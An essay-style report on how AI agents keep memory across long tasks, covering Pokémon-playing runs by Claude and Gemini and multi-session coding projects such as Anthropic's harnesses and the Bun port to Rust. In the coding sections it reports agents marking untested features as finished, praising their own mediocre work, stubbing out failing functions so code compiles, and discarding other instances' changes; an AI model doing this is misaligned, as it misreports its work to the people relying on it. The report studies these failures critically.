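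Claude's spatial reasoning remained weak. In one puzzle, it took nearly a day to realize that it should keep pushing a boulder left. Memory can't explain the delay, because both its notes and its saved screenshots showed a switch to the left of the boulder. Its vision also still failed at times. In Silph Co., it mistook a door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out how to use the key card, so it left and solved the problem on a later visit.

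Opus 4.7 was quicker than Opus 4.5 to give up on something that wasn't working. This usually helped within a puzzle, but it was often wasteful across the wider game, because Claude would leave a dungeon it could have finished and travel across the region to do something else. For example, it left one dark tunnel to get a move that lights the way, although the harness already marked the tiles where it could walk. When Claude returned to an unfinished task, it also had only its notes to work from.

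After narrowly losing to the last opponent, Claude bought healing items and revives. In the deciding fight, it remembered that it had a revive and used it.

### How much of this was the model

Before the Opus 4.7 run, Hershey gave Claude a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots. He also let it press more buttons in a single step, including several presses of the button that advances dialogue and menus. By then he had removed other help, including the critic, hints about the visuals and limits on the notes.

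The zoom tool seems to have mattered less than one might expect, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. It did help Claude see which way the arrows pointed in the Team Rocket Hideout. Saved screenshots gave Claude a visual memory that survived compaction, but they made only a small difference in the published examples. In one, Claude walked past a Pokémon Center because it mistook the blue-roofed building for a shop. When it later saw the real shop, it used a saved screenshot to work out that the earlier building was probably the center.

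Longer button sequences may have helped more. They let Claude run from a random battle in fewer steps, so interruptions in Victory Road took up less of its context. They also make the step counts misleading, because Opus 4.7 may have pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even where it used fewer steps.

Nobody seems to have run the older models in the new harness, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness. Most models also have only one long run, and a chance event, such as Claude throwing away an item or picking up a key for no clear reason, can change a run by tens of thousands of steps. The step counts are good evidence that Claude got stuck and roughly where, but not of how much better one model is than another.

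### Fable 5 and the claim of vision alone

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, "with a minimal, vision-only harness". According to the caption of Anthropic's time-lapse video, Claude used only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. Earlier models had struggled even with helpful tools.

The announcement doesn't describe Claude's memory in this run. Its statement about memory concerns a different game, Slay the Spire, in which file-based notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. But "vision-only" describes what Claude could see of the game, and it can hardly mean that Claude had no summaries or notes. In Hu's attempt to replicate the run, a typical turn added about 1,070 tokens to the context. At that rate, a million-token window would fill after about 930 turns,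 and Hu's run needed 1,785 turns just to win the first badge.

Hu is a Pokémon fan who had already built a small harness. Since Anthropic had published no code, step count or cost, Hu inferred a likely design from the company's other publications. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, which it could rewrite at any time. Every 20 turns, the history was condensed into a summary. The model had no navigator or critic, and the game, a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, kept running while the model computed its next move.

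Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It was on the road to Mt. Moon when Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns. The notes clearly helped. After bumping into a ledge early on, the model wrote down that it could cross ledges only downwards, and the rule survived dozens of summaries. The model never had trouble with a ledge again, though it retested some walls it should have remembered.

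One badge out of eight is too little evidence for Hu's conclusion that finishing the game is now a matter of budget, not capability. Opus 4.5 also moved quickly through the early game, then spent 50,000 steps in one building and 112,000 in another. The replication does make Anthropic's claim more believable, because it shows that Fable 5 can make steady progress from screenshots and a short set of notes, whereas earlier models needed much more help.

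In an earlier test with the harness, a small local model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and trusted this for more than 1,800 turns, though the screen could have shown otherwise. Hu abandoned the run and added a rule to the prompt that the model should treat its notes as past guesses and test any claim of being stuck by taking an action. Fable 5 played with this rule in place, so the prompt was partly responsible for how well it handled its notes.

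### Knowledge from training

Fable 5 also knew a lot about FireRed before it started. At turn 78, its notes already included a plan to collect Oak's Parcel, an item it received 141 turns later. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on such knowledge, which models learn in training from the many online guides to the game. This knowledge makes memory harder to judge, because an agent that has lost a note may still know where to go. Fable 5 seemed to know Pokémon Crystal in less detail, and with the same harness it failed to get past one early road in 763 turns.

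The notes may have mattered more in a second successful run, on Pokémon Sapphire. In this run, described in Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, the prompt no longer specified what to record, and Fable 5 added battle plans, a small town map and a list of finished tasks. The notes grew from an average of 858 characters to 1,155, and Fable 5 earned the first badge after about 1,110 turns. Hu credits the better notes and longer button sequences, but the game was different too, so a single run can't show how much either contributed.

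Fable 5's notes also listed the game as Pokémon Ruby throughout, which was wrong, and Claude never checked. Ruby is nearly the same as the version it was playing, so the mistake did no visible harm.

Hu then chose a fan-made game from January 2026 that hardly anyone had written about, so that the model's training would help it less. *The Brave Wanderer* compares the result with the FireRed run.

| After 2,000 turns | FireRed | Fan-made game |
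|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge won | Middle of the first mission |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in Claude's text | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

The fan-made game also has a harder opening, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge. Hu takes the number of updates in the last row as a sign that Claude's memory worked as well as before, and attributes Claude's trouble to the difficulty of turning pixels into a map. But that number measures only how often Claude wrote notes, and one of its worst mistakes was in their content.

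At turn 456, Claude stood in front of a building it described as looking like a Pokémon Center, but walked on because it was searching for a warehouse. The harness then summarized the history about 55 times before a character sent Claude to the island's Pokémon Center at turn 1,570. Claude recorded the task correctly but went back to its base instead, and almost 400 turns later it was still guessing in its notes where the center might be. A one-line note of the building's location would have been enough, but at turn 456 Claude had no reason to think it would need one.

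## Gemini's Pokémon runs and the effect of a stronger harness

Claude missed the Pokémon Center for more than a thousand turns because it had walked past the building without noting it. Gemini would have been less likely to miss it, because its harness kept a map of everywhere it had been, including the doors. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue in March 2025. He explains on the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), that he thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

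### What the harness supplied

On each turn, Gemini received a screenshot and a text description of its surroundings, which the harness built from the game's memory. The table combines Zhang's description of the harness with the one in Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

| Support | What it did | What it mainly replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the game's memory | Gave the player's position, the team's condition and the type of each tile as text | Vision |
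| Explored-area map | Stored every tile Gemini had explored, with a count of its visits | Memory |
| Summaries | Replaced the history about every 100 actions, and compressed the older summaries every 1,000 | Memory |
| Goal list | Kept three main goals and several smaller ones in the context | Memory |
| Pathfinder | Planned routes through mazes | Planning |
| Boulder Puzzle Strategist | Worked out which way to push boulders | Planning |
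| Guidance Gemini | Criticized the play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next | Planning |

The last three were separate instances of Gemini with specialized instructions, so they had no more knowledge of the game than the main agent.

The text replaced vision almost completely. When Zhang removed the screenshots during one part of the game, Gemini played about as well. Gemini's progress is therefore a poor basis for judging Claude's memory, because Claude spent much of its time on a tree, a key card and floor switches that it failed to see.

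The map was more reliable than notes because the harness added each tile automatically. Gemini didn't have to decide what to record, and it couldn't delete a correct entry the way Claude deleted its route through Mt. Moon. But the map didn't record Gemini's reasons for going anywhere, so it could show that Gemini had visited a room twelve times but not what Gemini had been looking for.

A record of visits also helps only if the model acts on it. In *Research Notes*, a developer's account of running three models on Pokémon Red, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could see blue squares marking the places it had already been, but they helped only slightly. Claude used them better in one forest after the developer told it to do a depth-first search (following each path to its end before returning to the last untried turning), but it still gave up just short of the exit.

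The pathfinder helped Gemini plan and reduced how much it had to remember. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post comparing the two projects, an agent that spends all day in a maze forgets its plan before it gets out. With the pathfinder, Gemini could probably cross an already explored maze in a turn or two, usually before the harness next summarized the history.

Gemini had no notes file for the Blue runs, so it had to carry its own conclusions forward mainly in the goal list and the summaries. In June 2025, during the second run, Zhang's page still listed notes as a possible addition.

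### Two runs through Pokémon Blue

Gemini finished its first run on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours and more than 100,000 actions. Zhang was still developing the harness during this run. He says he improved Gemini's general reasoning and gave no specific hints, except for telling it that it had to talk to one character twice to get a key. He also added the Boulder Puzzle Strategist after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road and was making slow progress on the others. Adding a tool for one kind of puzzle while Gemini was struggling with it seems fairly close to giving a specific hint.

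For the second run, which began on 22 May, Zhang finalized the harness beforehand and planned to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini permanently stuck. Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run, even though it went through the Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional dungeon it had previously skipped. The finished harness probably helped a great deal, but Zhang also used a newer version of the model and a different prompt, so the improvement can't be attributed to the harness alone.

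Even with the harness, playing the game required a capable model. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find paths simpler than those 2.5 Pro could plan.

### An item from another game

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. At several points Gemini became convinced that it needed the TEA and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

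The false belief came from Gemini's training, which covered both versions of the story. Nothing on the screen contradicted it, because the guard is thirsty in both. Google doesn't reproduce the goal list from these hours, but it links such fixations to how Gemini set its goals and to the advice of Guidance Gemini. Most likely, Gemini adopted "find the TEA" as a goal, and the harness put that goal back into the context at every call.

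The summaries would have reinforced the goal. If Gemini had spent 100 actions looking for TEA, the harness's summary of them would naturally describe an agent that needed TEA. The goal and the summary would then seem to confirm each other, although both came from the same mistake. Guidance Gemini was a weak check on this because it read the same context and had the same training.

Searching couldn't easily correct Gemini's belief that it needed TEA either, because each time it failed to find the item in one building, the item could still have been in the next. Buying a drink and offering it to the guard would have shown whether the belief was true, but Gemini had little reason to try this while it was sure it needed TEA.

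Google calls it "context poisoning" when misinformation about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. This can take a very long time to undo. In one case, Gemini went in and out of a house, hoping to make a guard move. Poisoned contexts also led Gemini to deliberately let its whole team faint, as Claude did in Mt. Moon.

Deleting the false goal would probably have helped only until Gemini next reasoned about the guard, because the model could recall the TEA from its training again. Claude's false belief about Mt. Moon did not come from its training, so correcting the note would have had a good chance of ending it.

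For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game's events and item locations. Google says this seems to have worked at least partly, since Gemini avoided several false beliefs from other games. The instruction may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge in a few important places.

### Repeating old actions

Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in more than a million tokens, but when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

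Context length alone is unlikely to be the cause of the main agent's repetition. The pathfinder often had more than 100,000 tokens in its context and still found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. It was solving a self-contained problem, whereas the main agent's context was full of its own earlier choices. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they receive, such as a long record of walking into the same wall.

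A hard puzzle could also produce the same result even if length had no effect, because a stuck agent will both build up a long history and repeat itself. Google calls the observation anecdotal and gives no counts. A better test would stop the agent partway through a puzzle and compare how it continues with its full history and with a short summary.

Zhang added the summaries so that the model would have fewer tokens to read. The summaries may also have made the model less likely to repeat itself by removing old actions from its context, as long as they recorded which attempts had failed.

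### Notes and tools of its own

Zhang's later runs gave Gemini much more control over what it kept. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemini completed Pokémon Yellow Legacy in hard mode in August 2025 and Pokémon Crystal that November. From Yellow Legacy onwards, Zhang replaced his hand-written specialists with general tools that let Gemini edit a notepad, run code and define its own sub-agents, so it could store procedures as well as facts.

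One of these procedures was a set of instructions for battles. In the final series of fights in Yellow Legacy, Gemini faced the first opponent 18 times and reached the champion four times, winning on the fourth. Between about turn 138,000 and turn 160,500, it repeatedly expanded the battle instructions and cut them back. It eventually divided them among several named checks under one main agent. Each defeat gave Gemini evidence about the current version of the instructions, while it rarely got such evidence about a note on an item's location. It's unclear from the win how much the rewriting helped, because luck also affects these battles.

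In Crystal, Gemini made a table in its notepad for a puzzle in which switches open and close doors. Claude needed this kind of record for the similar barriers in the Cinnabar Mansion. The switch puzzle still took Gemini days, because its table lacked a hint from a post-battle conversation it had skipped.

The Yellow Legacy run also shows how a saved instruction can keep an agent from correcting a mistake. Gemini wanted to use the move Fly to get to the Power Plant, which Fly can't reach. After overshooting in a menu several times, it deleted its old menu tool and wrote a new one. It then saved an instruction to use the new tool and "trust its output".

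The tool never ran because Gemini put "Down" in the list of buttons, where it had to put the word "tool" to start it. The harness pressed Down and ignored the rest of the request. Gemini took this as the tool's advice and sent the same request 842 times. Throughout the loop, it wrote self-assessments that called its belief about the Power Plant an untested assumption and warned against confirmation bias, but it then tried to test the assumption with the tool that wasn't running.

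The loop lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. It ended when Gemini noticed that the menu had returned to its starting town, concluded that the Power Plant wasn't on the list, and walked there. The menu has only about a dozen entries, so the 842 presses had probably cycled past that town many times already.

Gemini mostly created new tools in the first 50 to 200 turns after meeting an obstacle. After 500 turns without progress, it stopped creating them and repeated what it was already doing. This resembles the repetition in the Blue runs and has the same two possible explanations.

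### Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the Crystal race, Zhang ran Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns and with about 60 percent fewer tokens. Because both models had the same tools and notepad, this result is much better evidence of a difference between models than any comparison with Claude.

The largest gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro came at a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous, but after its safer ideas failed, it stepped into one and found the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions and needed 16,403 turns to get its fourth badge. A better record of the lighthouse would not have helped it much, because it was not testing its assumptions.

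Accounts differ on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat Red, the hidden last opponent, while 2.5 Pro won only four badges. Aigazine's *GOOGL Gemini 3 Pro beats Pokémon Crystal in 24,178 turns* reports that 2.5 Pro also finished, after 42,108 turns. Both could be true only if 2.5 Pro kept playing long after the race, and neither outlet is a strong source. Each model also ran the race only once, so one lucky step into a pit could account for a difference of thousands of turns.

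### A harness that the agent rewrites

During the first Blue run, Zhang watched Gemini fail and then changed the harness. Continual Harness automates his part. At regular intervals, a second instance of the model, called the Refiner, reads the recent history and looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls or goals that have stalled. It can then edit four things:

- the agent's standing instructions
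- its sub-agents
- its skills, which are reusable routines, some of them written as code
- its memory entries

The agent can edit these itself as well. The changes apply from the next step, and the game never restarts.

Karten and colleagues compared Continual Harness with two fixed harnesses. The minimal one gave the model the screen, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a generic prompt, but no stored memory, skills or sub-agents. The expert one had hand-built tools for the game, including a pathfinder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. On both Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, Continual Harness needed far fewer button presses than the minimal harness and closed most of the gap to the expert one. It did worst inside gyms, where dialogue and battles matter more than navigation.

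The table shows how much of Emerald each model completed in 24 hours, measured against 31 milestones that end at the third gym. Each figure is the median of at least three runs.

| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98%, $215 | 100%, $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 13% or less, at a similar or higher cost |

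The Flash result comes from the best version, which started with the harness from an earlier run. Results for Flash varied a lot. Flash-Lite was too weak to maintain its own tools and did better without them.

Within a year of the first Blue run, Gemini 3.1 Pro got through the early part of a Pokémon game with almost none of Zhang's supports. The minimal harness had no explored-area map, goal list, pathfinder or notes. It still provided the text map, which partly replaced vision, and the first three gyms are a much easier test of memory than a whole game.

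Most of the benefit of Continual Harness came from the skills. The best navigation routines at first produced routes nearly 50 percent longer than ideal, but repairs soon cut the excess to below 10 percent. The stored memories contributed much less. The agent saw the titles of all its entries at every step, but it rarely opened or cited one, and most went unused. It may have learned something from the titles alone, which counting opened and cited entries would miss. Agents that inherited memories from an earlier run did consult them at difficult points such as Mt. Moon.

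A bad edit stays in effect until the agent or the Refiner repairs it. The Refiner fixed many faulty skills within the same run because frequent use exposed their failures, but it tended to leave rarely used skills unrepaired. False memories about the game may be harder to catch than faulty code because they produce no error messages.

One experiment suggests that new edits can also replace older parts that work. Agents playing Red inherited a successful harness and kept editing it. From about step 213, they replaced the inherited sub-agents with new ones that hadn't been through the same repairs, and their progress fell below even that of agents with the minimal harness. But they called sub-agents only a handful of times, so losing the good ones probably did more harm than using the bad ones. The evidence is also inconsistent, because the appendix of *Continual Harness* describes this decline,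 while the main text reports that the same group was more efficient than agents starting from scratch at every milestone on Red.

### Why completion times do not rank models

GPT-5.1 reportedly finished Crystal in 108 hours, about a quarter of the 424.5 hours Gemini 3 Pro took. The two models played in different harnesses, and Gemini's total includes time when it wasn't playing. Zhang, quoted in alphabetting's discussion thread *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, says the model was often overloaded, which caused long periods of downtime.

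Counting steps removes the waiting time, but a step can cover one button press or many, as in Claude's runs. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps and OpenAI's earlier o3 needed 18,184, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed more than 100,000 actions to finish nearly the same game. Because steps vary in size, we can infer little about the models from the ratio of these counts.

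*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard test to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Agents play the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, while the game continues in real time. People take an average of 82 minutes. Among five models run in the same harness, Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, but it used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro, so time and action count can rank models differently even when everything else is the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's speed.

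The ranking also changed in a competition where the teams built their own agents. The winning team finished in just over 40 minutes with 1,608 steps, while the team that came fifth by time needed only 649 steps. The winner's agent used a small, fast neural network that the team had trained from scripts written by a language model.

Newer results from a shared setup still cover only the start of the game. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 won the first badge in Pokémon Blue after 160,021 frames of game time, compared with 283,474 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 477,140 for Grok 4.6. The human record is about 40,000. These differences are large, but the first badge comes long before the places where Claude got stuck for weeks.

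Coding harnesses did badly in the PokéAgent tests. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI used the same leading models that succeeded in the harness built for Pokémon, but couldn't play coherently over thousands of decisions. Karten and colleagues found that these agents often misjudged their progress in the game, and attribute this to weak long-term memory and plans without enough detail. They suggest that such a task needs a different design from a coding job that fits in one session.

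## Coding projects spread over many sessions

A coding agent can usually check its notes more easily than an agent playing Pokémon, because it can run the program it is building. Even so, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) reports that Opus 4.5, one of the strongest coding models in late 2025, didn't produce a large application good enough to release when given a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". It worked through many contexts and had compaction.

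### How the projects failed

The agent tended to try to build the whole application at once. It often ran out of context in the middle of a feature, leaving half-written code with no explanation. In the next session, the agent had to guess what it had been doing and spent much of its time getting the basic application to run again. Compaction didn't reliably prevent this, because the summary sometimes left the next steps unclear.

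Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see several working features and declare the job finished. Agents also marked individual features as finished without testing them as a user would. They ran unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time, or sent a request to the server, and missed that the feature didn't work in the browser.

Of these failures, only the unexplained half-finished work clearly comes from lost memory. Trying to do everything at once is poor planning. The new session that declared the project finished had no record of what remained, but agents also stop too early on programs they have worked on from the start, so lost memory may not be the cause.

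Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, asked agents to rebuild a program using its documentation and a working copy. The agents could run the original but couldn't read its source code or see the tests that scored their work. When rebuilding atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped once its own checks passed, although its version passed only 47 percent of the hidden tests.

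The researchers then added an instruction to first try every command and option of the original and record the results. With this instruction, the score on atlas rose to 75 percent. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88 percent without it. Models therefore seem to finish prematurely largely because they fail to check, and newer models are less prone to this.

### A first session that prepares the rest

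Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session, called the initializer, prepare the project. It has the same model, tools and harness as the other sessions but a different prompt. It writes a list of features, a script named init.sh that starts the program, and a progress file in which each session records what it did. It also makes the first commit in Git, a version control system that stores successive versions of a project's files.

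For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at first. An entry for the budget program might look like this:

```
{
  "description": "Show total spending for each month",
  "steps": [
    "Load the three sample statements",
    "Open the page for March",
    "Compare the total with a separate sum"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

In each later session, the agent reads the progress file, the Git log and the feature list, starts the program, and checks that the basic functions still work. It then builds one feature, tests it, marks it as passing, commits the code and updates the progress file. The feature list makes it harder for the agent to declare the project finished too soon, because it shows how many entries still fail. Working on one feature at a time makes the agent less likely to run out of context halfway through a large piece of work.

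Anthropic allowed later sessions to change only the "passes" field and strongly instructed them not to remove or edit tests. It chose JSON because the model was less likely to improperly overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text file.

The user explained the refund rule after work had begun, so it wasn't in the original list, and under the restriction a later session can't add it. The agent would have to put the rule in the progress file, where nothing requires a later session to test it.

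The design is also slow. In *autonomous coding*, a package built on the same pattern, each session after the first takes 5 to 15 minutes, according to its documentation. At one feature per session, 200 features would take 17 to 50 hours.

### One session, step by step

This hypothetical example shows how a session on the budget program might go if the progress file still contained the outdated note from the beginning of the report.

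```
 1  Check the directory     /work/budget
 2  Read progress file      "Parser for the third bank finished,
                            all tests pass. Next: monthly totals."
 3  Read feature list       23 of 40 features pass
 4  Read Git log            newest:  Read the day before the month
                            earlier: Update progress file
                            earlier: Finish parser for third bank
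 5  Run init.sh             program starts
 6  Run tests               1 of 61 fails: for the first bank,
                            03/04 should mean 4 March
 7  Inspect newest commit   one line changed; all banks now
                            read the day first
 8  Edit parser             day first for the third bank only
 9  Run tests               61 of 61 pass
10  Commit the repair
11  Write monthly totals
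12  Run whole program       March total matches a separate sum
13  Edit feature list       monthly totals: passes = true
14  Update progress file and commit
```

The test at step 6 contradicts the progress file. The Git log shows the reason, which is that the date format changed after the file was last updated. The agent can conclude that the note was probably true when it was written in the previous session, and it knows which change to inspect. If the agent had trusted the note and started on the monthly totals, a payment made on 4 March would have appeared in April.

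At step 14, the agent should record the cause of the bug as well as the repair. Otherwise, in a later session, it might notice that the banks use different date orders, mistake this for an inconsistency and try to fix it again.

### What commits and tests add

A progress file contains only the agent's account of its work, while a Git commit stores the changed files along with the agent's message. If the agent describes a commit as "small cleanup" but has changed how the code reads every date, the next session can still see the altered line and restore the previous version.

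A test checks the current program, so its result can't go out of date the way a note in a progress file can. But the agent often writes the tests itself, so they can repeat its mistakes. In the example above, if the agent had counted refunds as income in both places, the separate sum at step 12 would also be wrong. The feature would pass, and the agent would have no reason to check it again in a later session.

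Tests that operate the finished program catch more bugs than tests of its parts. Anthropic gave Claude a tool for controlling a browser and says this dramatically improved Claude's work. But Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert windows through the tool, and features that relied on those windows had more bugs.

Anthropic gives no figures comparing projects with and without these aids. Its account is good evidence that the failures occurred, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the feature list, the progress file or the browser.

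### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published a more elaborate design in *Harness design for long-running application development*. The design divides the work among three agents. One of them, a planner, expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The planner leaves out detailed technical decisions because a mistake in one would spread to everything built on it.

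A generator then writes the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agree in writing on what would count as finished. The agreement for one sprint, on a level editor for games, had 27 criteria. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it and checks the database. If the work falls below the threshold on any criterion, the sprint fails and the generator gets a description of the faults. The agents communicate through files.

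The separate evaluator addresses a weakness of the earlier design, in which the agent that built a feature also decided whether it worked. Agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Even as a separate evaluator, Claude would at first find a real fault, decide it didn't matter and approve the work. The engineer behind the design spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs and rewriting its prompt, so the finished harness includes much human correction.

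To test the design, the engineer gave the three agents and a single agent, all running Opus 4.5, the same request for a program that makes simple video games. The planner turned the one-sentence request into a plan for 16 features over ten sprints. The single agent's program looked complete, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a game that the engineer could play, although a wall too high to jump over blocked the way.

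The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run. It lasted six hours, according to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*.

The harness produced a working game and the single agent produced a broken one. That is a large difference, but there was only one run of each design, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The single agent also stopped after spending a small fraction of what the harness spent. A fairer comparison would tell the single agent to keep playing and repairing its game until it had spent as much.

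Lyu and colleagues compared a single agent, at equal cost, with a different design in which a main agent shares the building work with parallel subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, using subagents raised the final score by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well. Those subagents weren't primarily evaluators, so the result doesn't rule out a real benefit from Anthropic's design, but it suggests that some of the benefit might come from spending more.

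### What later models made unnecessary

Anthropic's earlier harness reset the context between sessions, partly because Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work early when it estimated that its context was nearly full, a behavior called context anxiety. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets and let the agents run as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

The engineer then tried to simplify the harness further. Removing many parts at once made the results worse, and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released during this work, the sprints were no longer necessary and the evaluator could run only at the end of the build. The planner was still useful because without it the generator began coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

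The simplified harness built a browser-based music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator then found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. After another round of work, it found that the record button switched on and off but didn't record anything. A stronger model could organize the whole build itself and still present an unfinished feature as finished.

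The evaluator is therefore worth using mainly when a task is close to the limit of what the model can do. On easier tasks, Opus 4.6 produced good work without it.

Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it has since cut more than 80 percent of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Smaller models may still need more help. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists early stopping and code verification among the topics in its guide to Haiku 5.5.

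### The Bun port

The largest of these projects was a port of an existing program to another programming language. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and includes tools for building and testing JavaScript projects. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and supervised the port, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the port's success.

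Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once. They wrote 690 million tokens in total, enough to fill a one-million-token context window 690 times. They also read about 78 billion tokens, mostly from the cache. Sumner estimates the cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Each instance had a small job and the shared information was in files, so no instance had to keep track of the project's history. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude saved the results in a porting guide. Other instances then examined the program's data structures and recorded how long each piece of memory had to remain available. An instance translating a file worked from these two documents and the original Zig code.

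The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors in the translated code. The harness saved them to a file and divided them among the instances, and later did the same with failing tests. These lists served as a progress file, but they came from the compiler and the tests rather than from Claude's account of what remained.

Sumner tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448, and for most of the 11 days he monitored the work and read the output. When he found a recurring mistake, he had Claude change the instructions for the whole process instead of repairing the code by hand, so every later instance started with the correction in its context.

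Some work was lost or had to be redone. About two minutes into the full translation, instances sharing a directory began running Git commands that set aside or discarded one another's uncommitted changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four copies of the project. Later, when he asked Claude to get every part to compile, some instances replaced functions with errors with empty stand-ins. This was a simple case of premature completion, because the stand-ins compiled but did nothing.

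Reviewers helped to stop this. For each change, two other instances looked for faults, and they saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it. One reviewer found code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

Sumner merged the port after Bun's full test suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most had little to do with memory and involved code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

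One regression does look like a failed handoff. Bun keeps a list of filenames that grows in blocks, and the Zig version normally gave each block room for 2,048. An instance of Claude wrote 64 in the Rust version and marked it in a comment as a stand-in to be replaced in a later phase. The comment was accurate and in the right place, but nobody acted on it, so the limit fell from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The tests evidently didn't use enough filenames to reveal the problem. A feature list with an entry for the missing value would probably have been safer.

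Some outside evidence suggests that the port works in practice. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched the released Claude Code program for traces of the Rust version and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that Anthropic distributed the port to its users, but it doesn't show how many bugs remain or whether the work would have taken three engineers about a year, as Sumner estimated.

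A port also suits this method unusually well. The old program specifies what the new one should do, and Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. The claude.ai clone had no such tests, and its agents had to decide for themselves what a finished application included.

Lyu and colleagues mention another large project, in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler. It too had a demanding check that didn't depend on the agents' notes, because the compiler had to build a Linux kernel that could boot.

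### A fresh start or the full history

None of these projects shows whether a coding agent does better with its full history, a summary or a fresh context. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* suggests considering a fresh context instead of compaction, because Sonnet 4.5 was very good at working out the state of a project from its files.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested how much a new agent gains from a record of earlier work. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points across 75 tasks that involved fixing real software bugs. A new agent then continued from the same files with one of four kinds of record. The table gives the results when the new agent used the same Qwen model. An event is an action by the model or a result from a tool.

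| What the new agent received | Bugs fixed | Median events | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Files and the full record | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| Files and a summary | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million |
| Files and notes with fixed headings | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |

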